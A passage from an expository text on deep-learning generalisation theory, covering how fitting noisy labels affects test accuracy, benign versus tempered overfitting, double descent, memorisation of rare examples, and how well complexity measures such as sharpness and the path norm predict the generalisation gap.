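The counting bound is compatible with the failure of wide matrix factorisations. The teacher argument's estimate of $\ln(1/p)$ grows with the student's width, so if the number of examples stays fixed, the error bound eventually passes 100 percent. The counting bound is also compatible with Chen and El Alaoui's result. In a linear classifier, all $d$ weights matter, so the same argument gives an error bound of about $d\ln Q/n$, which is also above 100 percent when examples are few. The counting bound also requires a function that gets every label right, and none exists in their setting because the clouds overlap.

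The width theorem relies on test measurements that are perpendicular to the training measurements. Photographs of the same kind of object have much in common, so the theorem doesn't imply that wide image classifiers picked at random are no better than chance. Valle Pérez and colleagues use the fact that wide random networks behave much like Gaussian processes, in which similar inputs tend to get similar scores. Training labels can then carry information about new images. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that the accuracy of random image classifiers changed little as the classifiers got wider.

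The results on depth are harder to reconcile. Random fits got better with depth in matrix factorisation but worse in Peleg and Hein's image classifiers. Alexander and colleagues suggest that other differences between the networks may have distorted the image results. But their theorem applies only to linear layers and a true matrix of rank 1, so it doesn't establish how depth affects a random ReLU classifier.

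## When does fitting wrong labels harm test accuracy?

Fitting wrong labels does little harm if each wrong label changes predictions only on inputs almost identical to the mislabelled one. Some methods limit the effect this way, mostly when the data have more dimensions than there are examples. Ordinary deep networks don't, and in experiments with two classes, when networks fitted every wrong label, the fraction of new inputs they misclassified was close to the fraction of training labels that were wrong.

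### How far each mistake spreads

A classifier with perfect training accuracy reproduces every wrong label in its training set. If the labels are entirely random, test accuracy falls to chance. If most labels are right, the loss in test accuracy depends on how the classifier labels new inputs near the mislabeled examples.

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training example. It fits any training set perfectly, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour. Suppose there are two well-separated classes and a random 10 percent of the training labels are wrong. A new input's nearest neighbour almost always belongs to the same true class, but its label is wrong with probability 0.1, so the error against true labels is 10 percent. If the test labels contain random mistakes at the same rate, a prediction counts as wrong when either the neighbour's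 label or the test label is wrong, but not both. The error is then $2\times0.1\times0.9$, or 18 percent. A classifier that always predicted the true class would have an error of 10 percent on that test set.

More data doesn't help, since a closer neighbour is just as likely to have a wrong label. A vote among the three nearest neighbours would lower the error against true labels to 2.8 percent, but it would no longer fit the training labels perfectly, because two correctly labelled neighbours can outvote a mislabelled example.

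A classifier can also fit all the mistakes and pass on almost none of them. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, built one for a toy problem. Each input has an informative number from 0 to 7 and 16 random bits, and the true class depends only on whether the number is at least 4. Labels are wrong 20 percent of the time for even numbers and 10 percent for odd ones, so no classifier can have an error below 15 percent on noisy test labels. The "memorise-and-smooth" classifier looks up the stored label if it has seen the exact input before. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same informative number. Nikolaou compared it with four standard methods on 4,096 training examples, and all five reached 99.9 percent training accuracy:

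| Method | Test error above the best possible (points) |
|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| Single decision tree | 13.1 |

Nikolaou proves that all perfect fits store the same amount of information about the label noise, so the amount memorised can't explain these differences. The methods differ in how much their predictions on new inputs depend on which training labels were wrong. In a random forest, each tree memorises wrong labels, but averaging over many trees smooths away their effect except at the training points.

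### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by what happens to their expected test error as the number of training examples grows without limit. $R^*$ is the lowest error any predictor could have on the noisy data, and $K$ is the number of classes, all equally common.

| Overfitting | Limit of the classification error | Limit of the squared error in regression |
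|---|---|---|
| Benign | $R^*$ | $R^*$ |
| Tempered | Between $R^*$ and $1-1/K$ | Above $R^*$ but finite |
| Catastrophic | $1-1/K$, the same as guessing | Infinite |

The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered, and so is joining neighbouring points with straight segments in regression with one input variable. Fitting a single polynomial through all $n$ points in that setting is catastrophic, because the curve oscillates widely between them. A benign fit must follow the true function almost everywhere, with a very narrow spike at each noisy point.

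### Room for the noise in linear regression

Even a linear model can produce something like these spikes if its inputs have enough dimensions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent reaches from zero. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions remain after the first $k$, giving less weight to uneven ones:

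$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

If the remaining variances are all equal, both simply count the directions. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. Up to constant factors, label noise with variance $\sigma^2$ then adds

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

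to the squared error on new data. With the largest variance set to 1, overfitting is benign if

$$\frac{r_0}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to0$$

So there must be few important directions compared with the number of examples, and far more unimportant ones. The first condition also limits the total variance, since the minimum-norm solution would otherwise miss much of the true pattern.

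For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 directions with variance 1, and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. If $b$ is at most 100, $k^*$ is 10, and the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Each input has a squared length of about 10 in the unimportant directions. If one training label is off by 1, the model can fit it by adding a tenth of that part of the input to its weights. The inner product of that part with a new input is about 0.03, so the new input's prediction changes by only about 0.003. A thousand such mistakes with random signs change the prediction by about 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the squared error.

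The conditions are hard to meet when the data distribution stays fixed as $n$ grows. Mallinar and colleagues calculated that if the variances fall like $k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, the squared error approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for the best predictor, so overfitting is tempered rather than benign. They also studied kernel regression, which predicts from similarities to the training inputs. With a Laplace kernel on $d$-dimensional data, the error approaches $(1+1/d)\sigma^2$, so the harm shrinks as the dimension grows. With a Gaussian kernel, the error grows without bound. A fixed penalty on large weights makes the fit benign for both kernels, but it no longer matches the training labels exactly. The calculation relies on approximations from physics that aren't fully rigorous, though its results matched simulations.

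Optimisers such as sign descent favour other norms, so the Euclidean result may not apply to them. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that overfitting can be benign under a range of other norms. It also shows that the effect of fitting wrong labels can be very different for Gaussian and non-Gaussian data, for example when the fit minimises the sum of absolute weights.

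### Classifiers and two-layer networks

Linear classifiers can hide mistakes in the same way. Suppose 100 training examples in 20,000 dimensions come from two Gaussian clouds, as in Chen and El Alaoui's model, but with each centre at a distance of 10 from the origin, and ten of the labels are wrong. The weight vector is again the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels. A mislabelled training example adds about $20{,}000/100=200$ to its own score in favour of its wrong label. The pattern learned from all the examples adds about 80 in favour of the true class, and random variation is about 16. The 200 exceeds the 80 by far more than the random variation, so the classifier fits all 100 labels. A new input isn't in the average, so its score has only the 80 and the random variation, and the classifier gets fewer than one new input in a million wrong.

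With 10,000 examples, a mislabelled input would contribute only about 2 to its own score. This weight vector would then no longer fit the wrong labels, and one that fit every label would have to distort the pattern more.

Overfitting is provably benign for many linear classifiers and some two-layer networks. But *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) surveys these proofs and reports that all of them require more input dimensions than training examples. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) reports that almost all results on networks still have this requirement, and it studies data of fixed dimension because such data are often more realistic. The proofs don't cover CIFAR-10, which has far more training images than numbers per image. At the other extreme, when a ReLU network takes only one number as input, overfitting is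 provably tempered in both classification and regression.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) shows that adding a constant to a linear classifier's score can raise the number of dimensions it needs to fit the training data perfectly and still predict well on new data, especially with label noise. The extra requirements make no difference when the noise in the inputs has the same variance in every direction.

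### Ordinary deep networks are tempered

Mallinar and colleagues trained a deep network, a Wide ResNet, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, using larger and larger training sets with various shares of the labels flipped. As the training sets grew, the error against true labels levelled off above zero, and it was higher when more labels were wrong. If overfitting were benign, the error would have approached zero whenever fewer than half the labels were flipped. ResNets trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and on photographed house numbers gave similar results.

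The curve of test error against the share of flipped labels approached a straight line with a slope of about one. At that slope, flipping 10 percent of the labels would raise the networks' error against true labels by about 10 percentage points, much as it would for the nearest-neighbour rule. Mallinar and colleagues had no explanation for this slope. Overfitting was not benign even when every input had the same true label. A three-layer network still failed to learn this from a large training set with a few flipped labels.

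Fitting wrong labels harms test accuracy late in training. When training stopped at the best point, before the ResNets had fitted the noise, their error against the true labels came close to zero as the training set grew. In a regression experiment, the test error was nearly optimal early on and rose once the training error dropped below the noise level. So these networks can learn the true pattern from noisy data, but they lose accuracy when training continues to a perfect fit.

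These experiments used datasets of moderate size, so their results can only estimate what happens in the limit of infinite data. Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether deep networks overfit benignly or catastrophically on other tasks.

### Typical networks with wrong labels

Gradient descent isn't necessarily to blame for tempered overfitting. Harel and colleagues proved that networks picked at random among all perfect fits are tempered too. As in the work of Buzaglo and colleagues, a small teacher network determines the true labels, but now a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. If the mistakes are independent of the inputs, the error on equally noisy test labels approaches

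$$2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

which is 18 percent for $\varepsilon=0.1$, the same as for the nearest-neighbour rule. The smallest network that fits the training set has the same limit. If mistakes are more common for some inputs than for others, there is only an upper bound, which is about 28 percent at this noise level.

A simplified version of the argument starts from the earlier formula $p_{n+1}=p_n\,a_{n+1}$, where $p_n$ is the share of randomly drawn networks that fit $n$ examples. Harel and colleagues constructed a network that fits the noisy labels by combining a copy of the teacher with a compact list of the mistakes. The list takes about

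$$H(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits per example, or 0.47 bits for $\varepsilon=0.1$. So $p_n$ is at least about $2^{-H(\varepsilon)n}$. Now suppose that a share $q$ of the random fits give a new input its true class. The new label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so adding the example changes $\log_2 p_n$ on average by

$$(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 q+\varepsilon\log_2(1-q)$$

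This is at most $-H(\varepsilon)$, with equality only when $q=1-\varepsilon$. Since $p_n$ can't fall faster than the construction allows, $q$ must be close to 90 percent. A typical network therefore gets about 10 percent of true labels wrong.

The theorem allows networks with far more weights than examples, but it requires weights of 0 or 1, units that are either on or off, and at least 16 layers. The result still matches the straight line that Mallinar and colleagues found, which suggests that, in this setting, ordinary training confines the errors caused by wrong labels no better than a random choice among perfect fits would.

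Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, allow continuous weights and let an adversary choose which labels to corrupt. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is corrupted and the depth grows suitably with the training set, their bound on the error is proportional to $W\varepsilon$, where $W$ is the network's width, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is of little use for wide networks. With a width of 100 and 10 percent of the labels wrong, $W\varepsilon$ alone is 10, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

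### Double descent

When the training set stays fixed and the model grows, the test error often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues named this curve "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the curve back to about three decades before it was named and also shows it in linear models.

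Test error peaks near the smallest model that can fit the training set. A model of that size can fit the set in very few ways, so it may need extreme weights to reproduce the noise in the labels. Suppose a linear model has one weight and one training example, with an input of 0.1 and a label that is off by 1. Fitting the label changes the weight by 10, so the prediction for a new input of 1 is off by 10. If the training example has a second input number, equal to 1, the minimum-norm solution changes the two weights by about 0.1 and 1. The prediction for the new input $(1,0)$ is then off by only about 0.1.

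For Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in every direction, the expected squared error that the noise adds with $n$ examples and $p$ weights is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ if } p<n-1,\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ if } p>n+1$$

With 100 examples and $\sigma^2=1$, this gives:

| Weights | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

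Overfitting is catastrophic close to the peak in test error. Far beyond the peak, the noise does little harm, but the model can still be poor. With 1,000 equally important directions and 100 examples, the minimum-norm solution recovers only about a tenth of the true weights on average. This is why Bartlett and colleagues' conditions also limit the total variance. Lavie and colleagues give a more favourable example, in which a model fits noisy points with polynomials and is biased towards low degrees. The error peaks when there are as many polynomials as points, but almost any much larger number of polynomials works well.

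In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found similar peaks in ResNets, simpler convolutional networks and transformers. They define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. This depends on the number of weights, the architecture, the training time and the data. The peak tends to occur where the effective complexity is close to the number of training examples.

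Wrong labels raise the peak in test error and move it to larger models, since fitting them takes more capacity. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the test error levelled off near the threshold, and a peak appeared when they added wrong labels. CIFAR-100 had a peak even without added noise. Data augmentation and extra training examples also move the peak to larger models, so more data can make a given model worse. Translation models of some sizes had a higher test loss when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000.

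Training longer can have the same effect as using a larger model. In some large networks, test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. With 10 percent label noise, the final error was sometimes lower than the first minimum. So stopping early isn't always better on a finite training set, even though its results were close to benign in Mallinar and colleagues' experiments.

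Regularisation can lower or remove the peak. Nikolaou used a small penalty on large weights to remove it from regression on random features. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) cites experiments in which averaging several networks also removed it. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports double descent with several optimisers and activation functions in networks trained on modular arithmetic with wrong labels. Stronger regularisation reduces the effective complexity of these networks, so a model that could fit the wrong labels may no longer do so, and often predicts the true labels for those examples instead.

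The peak is uncommon in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that one wouldn't expect it with early stopping and SGD, and that studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally don't show it. Researchers can calculate the curve exactly for linear models and some kernel methods, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says a complete theory is still missing.

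### When fitting rare examples helps

Avoiding a perfect fit can also reduce accuracy, because an unusual example may be correctly labelled. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models each class as a mixture of many groups, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few groups are common and many are rare, so a large training set contains many groups with only one example. If the rest of the data don't help predict that example's label, a classifier can label new members of the group correctly only by memorising the example.

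Some of these groups are so rare that they will hardly ever come up again, and memorising them is pointless. Others make up about $1/n$ of all data, so there will probably be more of them in a large test set. A single example doesn't show which kind of group it belongs to, so the best strategy is to fit them all. Feldman proves that

$$\text{expected error}\ \ge\ \text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times m$$

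where $m$ is the expected number of such single examples that the classifier gets wrong. The cost per example, $\tau_1$, is the average frequency of a group that appears exactly once in the training set:

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a group, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible frequencies. Feldman's example has 50,000 groups, 50,000 training examples and ten classes, and the $i$-th most common group has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17 percent of the training examples are the only ones from their group, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. Getting all of these examples wrong would add 8 points to the lowest possible test error, which is about 15 percent. A classifier that guessed their labels would get a tenth of them right, so it would add about 7 points.

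The same reasoning can apply to wrong labels. If a group has only one training example, and its label is more likely to be right than any other, predicting that label for the group is the best choice, though it will sometimes be wrong. If a group has 20 examples and two have wrong labels, a classifier can learn the true class from the other 18, and fitting the two mistakes can only hurt test accuracy. Feldman's argument therefore supports fitting rare examples, but not every wrong label.

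Feldman also defines a memorisation score for each training example, which is the probability that the trained classifier predicts the example's given label, minus the same probability after training without that example. The expected average score over the training set equals the expected generalisation gap, so it would be about 0.15 for a classifier with perfect training accuracy and 85 percent test accuracy.

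Feldman cites earlier results with differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the classifier. This prevents the classifier from memorising individual labels. Private training reached 98 percent test accuracy on MNIST and 82.7 percent on SVHN, compared with 99.2 and 92.8 percent for the same models trained without privacy. The gap fits the theory, but private training also adds random noise, which may cause part of it.

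In 2020, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory more directly. They estimated the memorisation scores by training thousands of networks on random subsets of standard image datasets. Removing the highly memorised examples lowered test accuracy, and some of these examples mattered mainly for a few very similar test images. This is good evidence that memorised examples are useful. But removing an image removes everything a network could learn from it, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a network would lose if it saw the same images without fitting their labels.

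## Which measurements of a trained network predict its test accuracy?

No known measurement of a trained network's weights and training scores reliably predicts its test accuracy. The best one in the largest comparison measures how much the weights can change before the network misclassifies many of its training examples. It put about three out of four pairs of similar networks in the right order by test accuracy, roughly as many as testing each network on 400 new images would. Several better-known measurements, including some taken from mathematical guarantees, put most pairs in the wrong order.

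### The main candidates

A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network and its training data that should increase with the generalisation gap. Most proposed measures combine the sizes of the weights with score margins. Let $W_i$ be the weights of layer $i$, and let $\gamma$ be a low but not extreme score margin on the training set. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) uses the margin that 90 percent of the training examples exceed, because the smallest margin depends on a single example.

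The margin alone isn't very informative, since scaling up the last layer increases it without changing any prediction. One version of the normalised margin divides it by the norms of the layers:

$$\frac{\gamma}{\lVert W_1\rVert_2\,\lVert W_2\rVert_2\cdots\lVert W_L\rVert_2}$$

Here $\lVert W_i\rVert_2$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch the difference between two inputs. ReLUs never stretch it further, so the product of the norms limits how fast the scores can change as an input moves. Up to a small constant factor, most training examples could move a distance equal to the ratio in any direction without changing class. A large ratio should therefore go with a small gap. In a ReLU network without bias terms, rescaling a layer multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

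Some measures multiply the layers' spectral or Frobenius (Euclidean) norms without using the margin. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the product unchanged, but scaling up the last layer alone increases it.

The path norm considers every path from an input number to a score. It multiplies the squared weights along each path and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{j\,\in\,\text{path}} w_j^2$$

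To compute the path norm without listing the paths, one can square all the weights, feed in an input of all ones, and add up the outputs. A unit with large incoming weights and no outgoing ones adds nothing to the path norm, although it adds to the Frobenius norm of its layer. The path norm responds to rescaling as the products do, and dividing it by $\gamma^2$ removes the effect of scaling up the scores.

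Another candidate is the distance from initialisation,

$$\sum_i\lVert W_i-W_i^0\rVert_F^2$$

where $W_i^0$ are the layer's starting weights. The idea is that a network that has hardly moved from its random start can't have memorised much. But this distance changes under any kind of rescaling, and it didn't single out the bad fit of Liu and colleagues.

Sharpness measures how much the training loss can rise when the weights change slightly:

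$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ L(w+\delta)-L(w)$$

Sharpness is the largest increase in training loss that a change to the weights of size at most $\rho$ can cause. At a minimum of the loss, for small $\rho$, it is about $\rho^2/2$ times the largest curvature. The usual argument for why low sharpness predicts high test accuracy is that the test loss is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only slightly where the curvature is low. Sharpness is also related to margins. A small change to the weights moves the boundary between the classes, and if that misclassifies no training examples, the boundary probably isn't close to many of them.

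### Identical networks with different sharpness

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues raised a serious objection to sharpness as a predictor of test accuracy. As Fan and colleagues explain it, multiplying one layer's weights by some factor and dividing the next layer's weights by the same factor leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but may greatly change its sharpness.

The model $g=uvx$, with one weight in each of two layers, is enough to show the problem. It computes $g=x$ with the weights $(1,1)$ and also with $(10,0.1)$. For the squared loss on the training point $x=1$ with label 1, the largest curvature at a perfect fit is $2(u^2+v^2)$. The table compares the two sets of weights, with a start at $(0.5,0.5)$ for the distance:

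| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of squared layer norms | 1 | 1 |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance from the start | 0.5 | 90.4 |
| Largest curvature | 4 | 200 |
| Largest curvature, relative to weight size | 4 | 4 |

The second version is 50 times as sharp because adding 0.01 to its small weight changes the score by 0.1. A larger factor increases the curvature further, without limit. So a network can be very sharp and still generalise well. But ordinary training may not end at such lopsided weights, and sharpness could still be useful for comparing networks trained in similar ways.

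The last row of the table shows a way around the objection. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, limits each weight's change in proportion to the size of that weight:

$$\max_{|\delta_j|\,\le\,\rho|w_j|}\ L(w+\delta)-L(w)$$

If rescaling makes a weight ten times as large, the change allowed in that weight also becomes ten times as large, so the maximum increase in loss stays the same. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that this keeps the measurement from being affected by the main rescalings that leave the outputs of ResNets and vision transformers unchanged.

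Adaptive sharpness depends on the overall size of the scores. After a perfect fit, scaling up the last layer sends both the cross-entropy and adaptive sharpness towards zero. One remedy is to divide each example's scores by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. Jiang and colleagues instead use the training error, which doesn't depend on the size of the scores. They look for the largest fraction $\alpha'$ by which every weight can change, in the worst combination, without the training error exceeding 10 percent. Their measure is $1/\alpha'^2$. Rescaling that preserves the predictions doesn't affect this measure, except through a small constant added to each weight's allowance.

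### Ten thousand networks and 40 measures

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on convolutional networks. They varied seven settings, with three values for each: batch size, learning rate, weight decay, dropout, depth, width and optimiser (SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp). They trained a network with each of the $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations on CIFAR-10, repeated the whole experiment five times, and ran it once on images of house numbers, for a total of over 10,000 networks.

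The researchers trained each network until its cross-entropy reached about 0.01 and discarded the few that never did. The remaining networks had training accuracy above 99 percent, so they fit the training data almost perfectly. If the researchers had stopped every network after the same number of epochs, some would have fitted the data better than others. Training loss alone would then have predicted the gap, making the test too easy. They also left out data augmentation because it often kept networks from reaching the target loss.

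They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A pair of networks is in the right order if the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. A score of 1 means every pair is in the right order, 0 means the ordering is no better than chance, and $-1$ means every pair is in the wrong order.

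A measure can score fairly well over all pairs just by tracking one setting, such as depth. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this experiment, so a measure that depends only on depth, and is random otherwise, scores 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differ in a single setting. For each of the seven settings, they took every group of three networks that share the other six, computed $\tau$ within each group, and averaged the results. The final score is the average over the seven settings, and it is 0.11 for the measure that depends only on depth.

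The table gives these scores on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five repetitions. The PAC-Bayes measure is essentially $\lVert w\rVert^2/(4\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the largest amount of random noise one can add to every weight before the average training error exceeds 10 percent.

| Measure | Average of seven settings | Learning rate | Depth | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size, $1/\alpha'^2$ | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
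| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| Path norm | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.12 | 0.53 | −0.91 | −0.19 |
| Number of parameters | −0.15 | 0 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.34 | −0.73 | 0.53 | −0.84 |
| Product of spectral norms, divided by the margin | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.91 | −0.78 |
| Sharpness bound relative to initialisation | −0.55 | −0.72 | −0.91 | −0.85 |

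The best measure is sharpness relative to weight size. Its score is positive for every setting. A score of 0.51 means that about 76 percent of pairs of networks are in the right order. On images of house numbers, the measure scored 0.52.

The worst measure uses the same $\alpha'$. It comes from a mathematical guarantee that combines $\alpha'$ with each weight's distance from its starting value and sums one term per weight. Its scores for depth and width are nearly the same as the parameter count's, so the number of terms seems to affect the measure far more than the sharpness does.

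The second-to-last measure in the table is the inverse square of the normalised margin. Its negative score means that networks with larger normalised margins tended to have larger gaps, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Depth accounts for part of this, because each extra layer adds a factor to the product of norms. But the score is also strongly negative for dropout and the learning rate. More dropout usually reduced the gap and increased the norms. The score for the margin without normalisation has a magnitude of only about 0.12, and its sign differs between the paper's tables.

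A small change to a formula can greatly change the score over all pairs. For the product of squared spectral norms, this score is $-0.56$. Taking the $d$-th root of the product, where $d$ is the number of layers, and multiplying it by $d$ raises the score to $+0.10$. This changes only how networks of different depths are ordered relative to each other, and the score for depth goes from $-0.91$ to $+0.91$.

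For comparison, Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the true gaps and used the result as a measure. When the noise had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, this measure scored 0.49, slightly less than the best real measure. A test on 400 images has a standard error of 2 points at 80 percent accuracy, so the best of the 40 measures ranked these networks about as well as a small labelled test set would.

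The ranking of the measures also depends on when training stops. When training stopped earlier, at a loss of 0.1, the sharpness measure's score fell to 0.26 and the path norm scored highest, at 0.35. Jiang and colleagues also tested how much information a measure adds when some of the settings are already known. In the least favourable case, with up to two settings known, the best sharpness measure removed only about 5 percent of the uncertainty about which of two networks had the larger gap.

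### Counting the worst case

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to the averaging. A measure that is right for nine kinds of change and always wrong for the tenth has a good average, but it can't be the reason why networks generalise. They propose to judge each measure by its worst result:

$$\max_{e}\ \Pr\big(\text{the measure and the gap change in opposite directions in }e\big)$$

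where $e$ runs over the experimental conditions, such as a particular change in width with everything else fixed.

"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (2020) tested how well 24 measures predict which of two networks will generalize better. It compared more than 1.6 million pairs, drawn from thousands of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and photos of house numbers with different widths, depths, learning rates and numbers of training examples. Each measure was judged by the kind of change it predicted worst. Every measure got at least one kind of change wrong 100 percent of the time, so by this standard none did better than a coin toss.

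Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. All of them predicted the effects of changing width and depth poorly, although some PAC-Bayes measures got the direction right in a large share of cases. Measures based on norms did best when only the learning rate changed.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how a measure can work in one setting and fail in another. Suppose training finds the maximum-margin classifier, scaled so that its smallest score margin is 1. An upper bound on its test error grows with the length of its weight vector, and this length may well predict the error across datasets, because a long vector means that the classes are hard to separate. But multiplying the weights by 10 after training makes the vector ten times as long without changing the error. Any predictive power the length has comes from how the data and the training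 method interact, which rescaling the weights doesn't change.

The worst-case test is fair for an explanation of generalisation, but it is stricter than most practical uses require. Someone choosing only a learning rate doesn't need a measure that also works across networks of different depths.

In a 2020 contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, teams wrote programs to rank unseen networks by test accuracy, using only the networks and their training data. The winners, Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, relied mainly on how compactly each class clusters inside the network and how the network classifies blends of training images, rather than on weight norms or sharpness.

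### Sharpness in newer networks

Most of the evidence that sharpness predicts test accuracy came from convolutional networks on small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied larger networks, mostly transformers. Their test was easier because they compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples, so depth and width did not vary. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error rise together, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

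One study measured adaptive sharpness in 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, dropout and data augmentation. The rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, whether or not the scores were normalised. The study also fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and the language model BERT. Overall, sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data from a different source than the training set.

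Sharpness did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate, which may explain much of its success in the earlier study. Higher learning rates tend to give flatter networks, and in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues they also usually gave a smaller gap, so sharpness predicted the gap well. Where a higher rate widens the gap instead, sharpness would be misleading.

These networks can differ in training loss, so comparing them isn't a clean comparison of perfect fits. But the researchers also analysed a simple model in which they knew what determined generalisation. In that model, different definitions of sharpness gave completely different trends, and the right definition depended on the data. They conclude that nobody yet understands this dependence for realistic data.

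### Flat fits to little data

Fan and colleagues found another case in which sharper networks have higher test accuracy. They trained some fully connected networks on 60 MNIST digits and others on all 60,000, then measured the sharpness of both using the training loss on the same 60 digits. They moved each network's weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, until the loss reached a threshold such as 0.1.

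The network trained on 60 digits was flatter by almost any definition, since its weights could usually move farther before the loss reached the threshold. But its test accuracy was only 67.5 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for the other network. Someone who had only the 60 digits and chose the flatter network would therefore choose the less accurate one.

Training finds sharper fits when there is more data. On MNIST, the largest distance the weights could move was roughly proportional to $D^{-0.18}$, where $D$ is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data shortens this distance by about a third. For a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the exponent was $-0.34$, and the same increase in data shortens the distance by more than half. During grokking on modular arithmetic, the region of low loss around the network's weights also shrank steadily between 500 and 5,000 epochs,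 while test accuracy increased greatly.

However, a sharper fit does not always generalise better. Adding wrongly labelled examples, even about 3 percent of the original number, made the fits sharper and less accurate on new data than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. When only the training method changed, flatter fits tended to generalise better. Small batches led to flatter and more accurate networks, as did sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the highest loss within a small neighbourhood of the weights.

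Fan and colleagues suggest that most sharp fits are bad, a few are excellent, and ordinary training on a small dataset finds neither kind. Flatness may therefore help us choose between two networks trained on the same data but be of little use for estimating the benefit of more data.

### When the measure changes and the test error doesn't

A useful measure should also stay about the same when test accuracy does. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) calls a measure fragile if small changes in training alter it drastically while the network performs about as well as before.

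The main example is the path norm of a ResNet-50 trained on 100 to 50,000 clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. The measurement is the square root of the path norm divided by the square root of the number of training examples. With SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, it was about 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and went both up and down. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude with more data. The test error barely changed in comparison. Dividing by the margin didn't make the curves agree.

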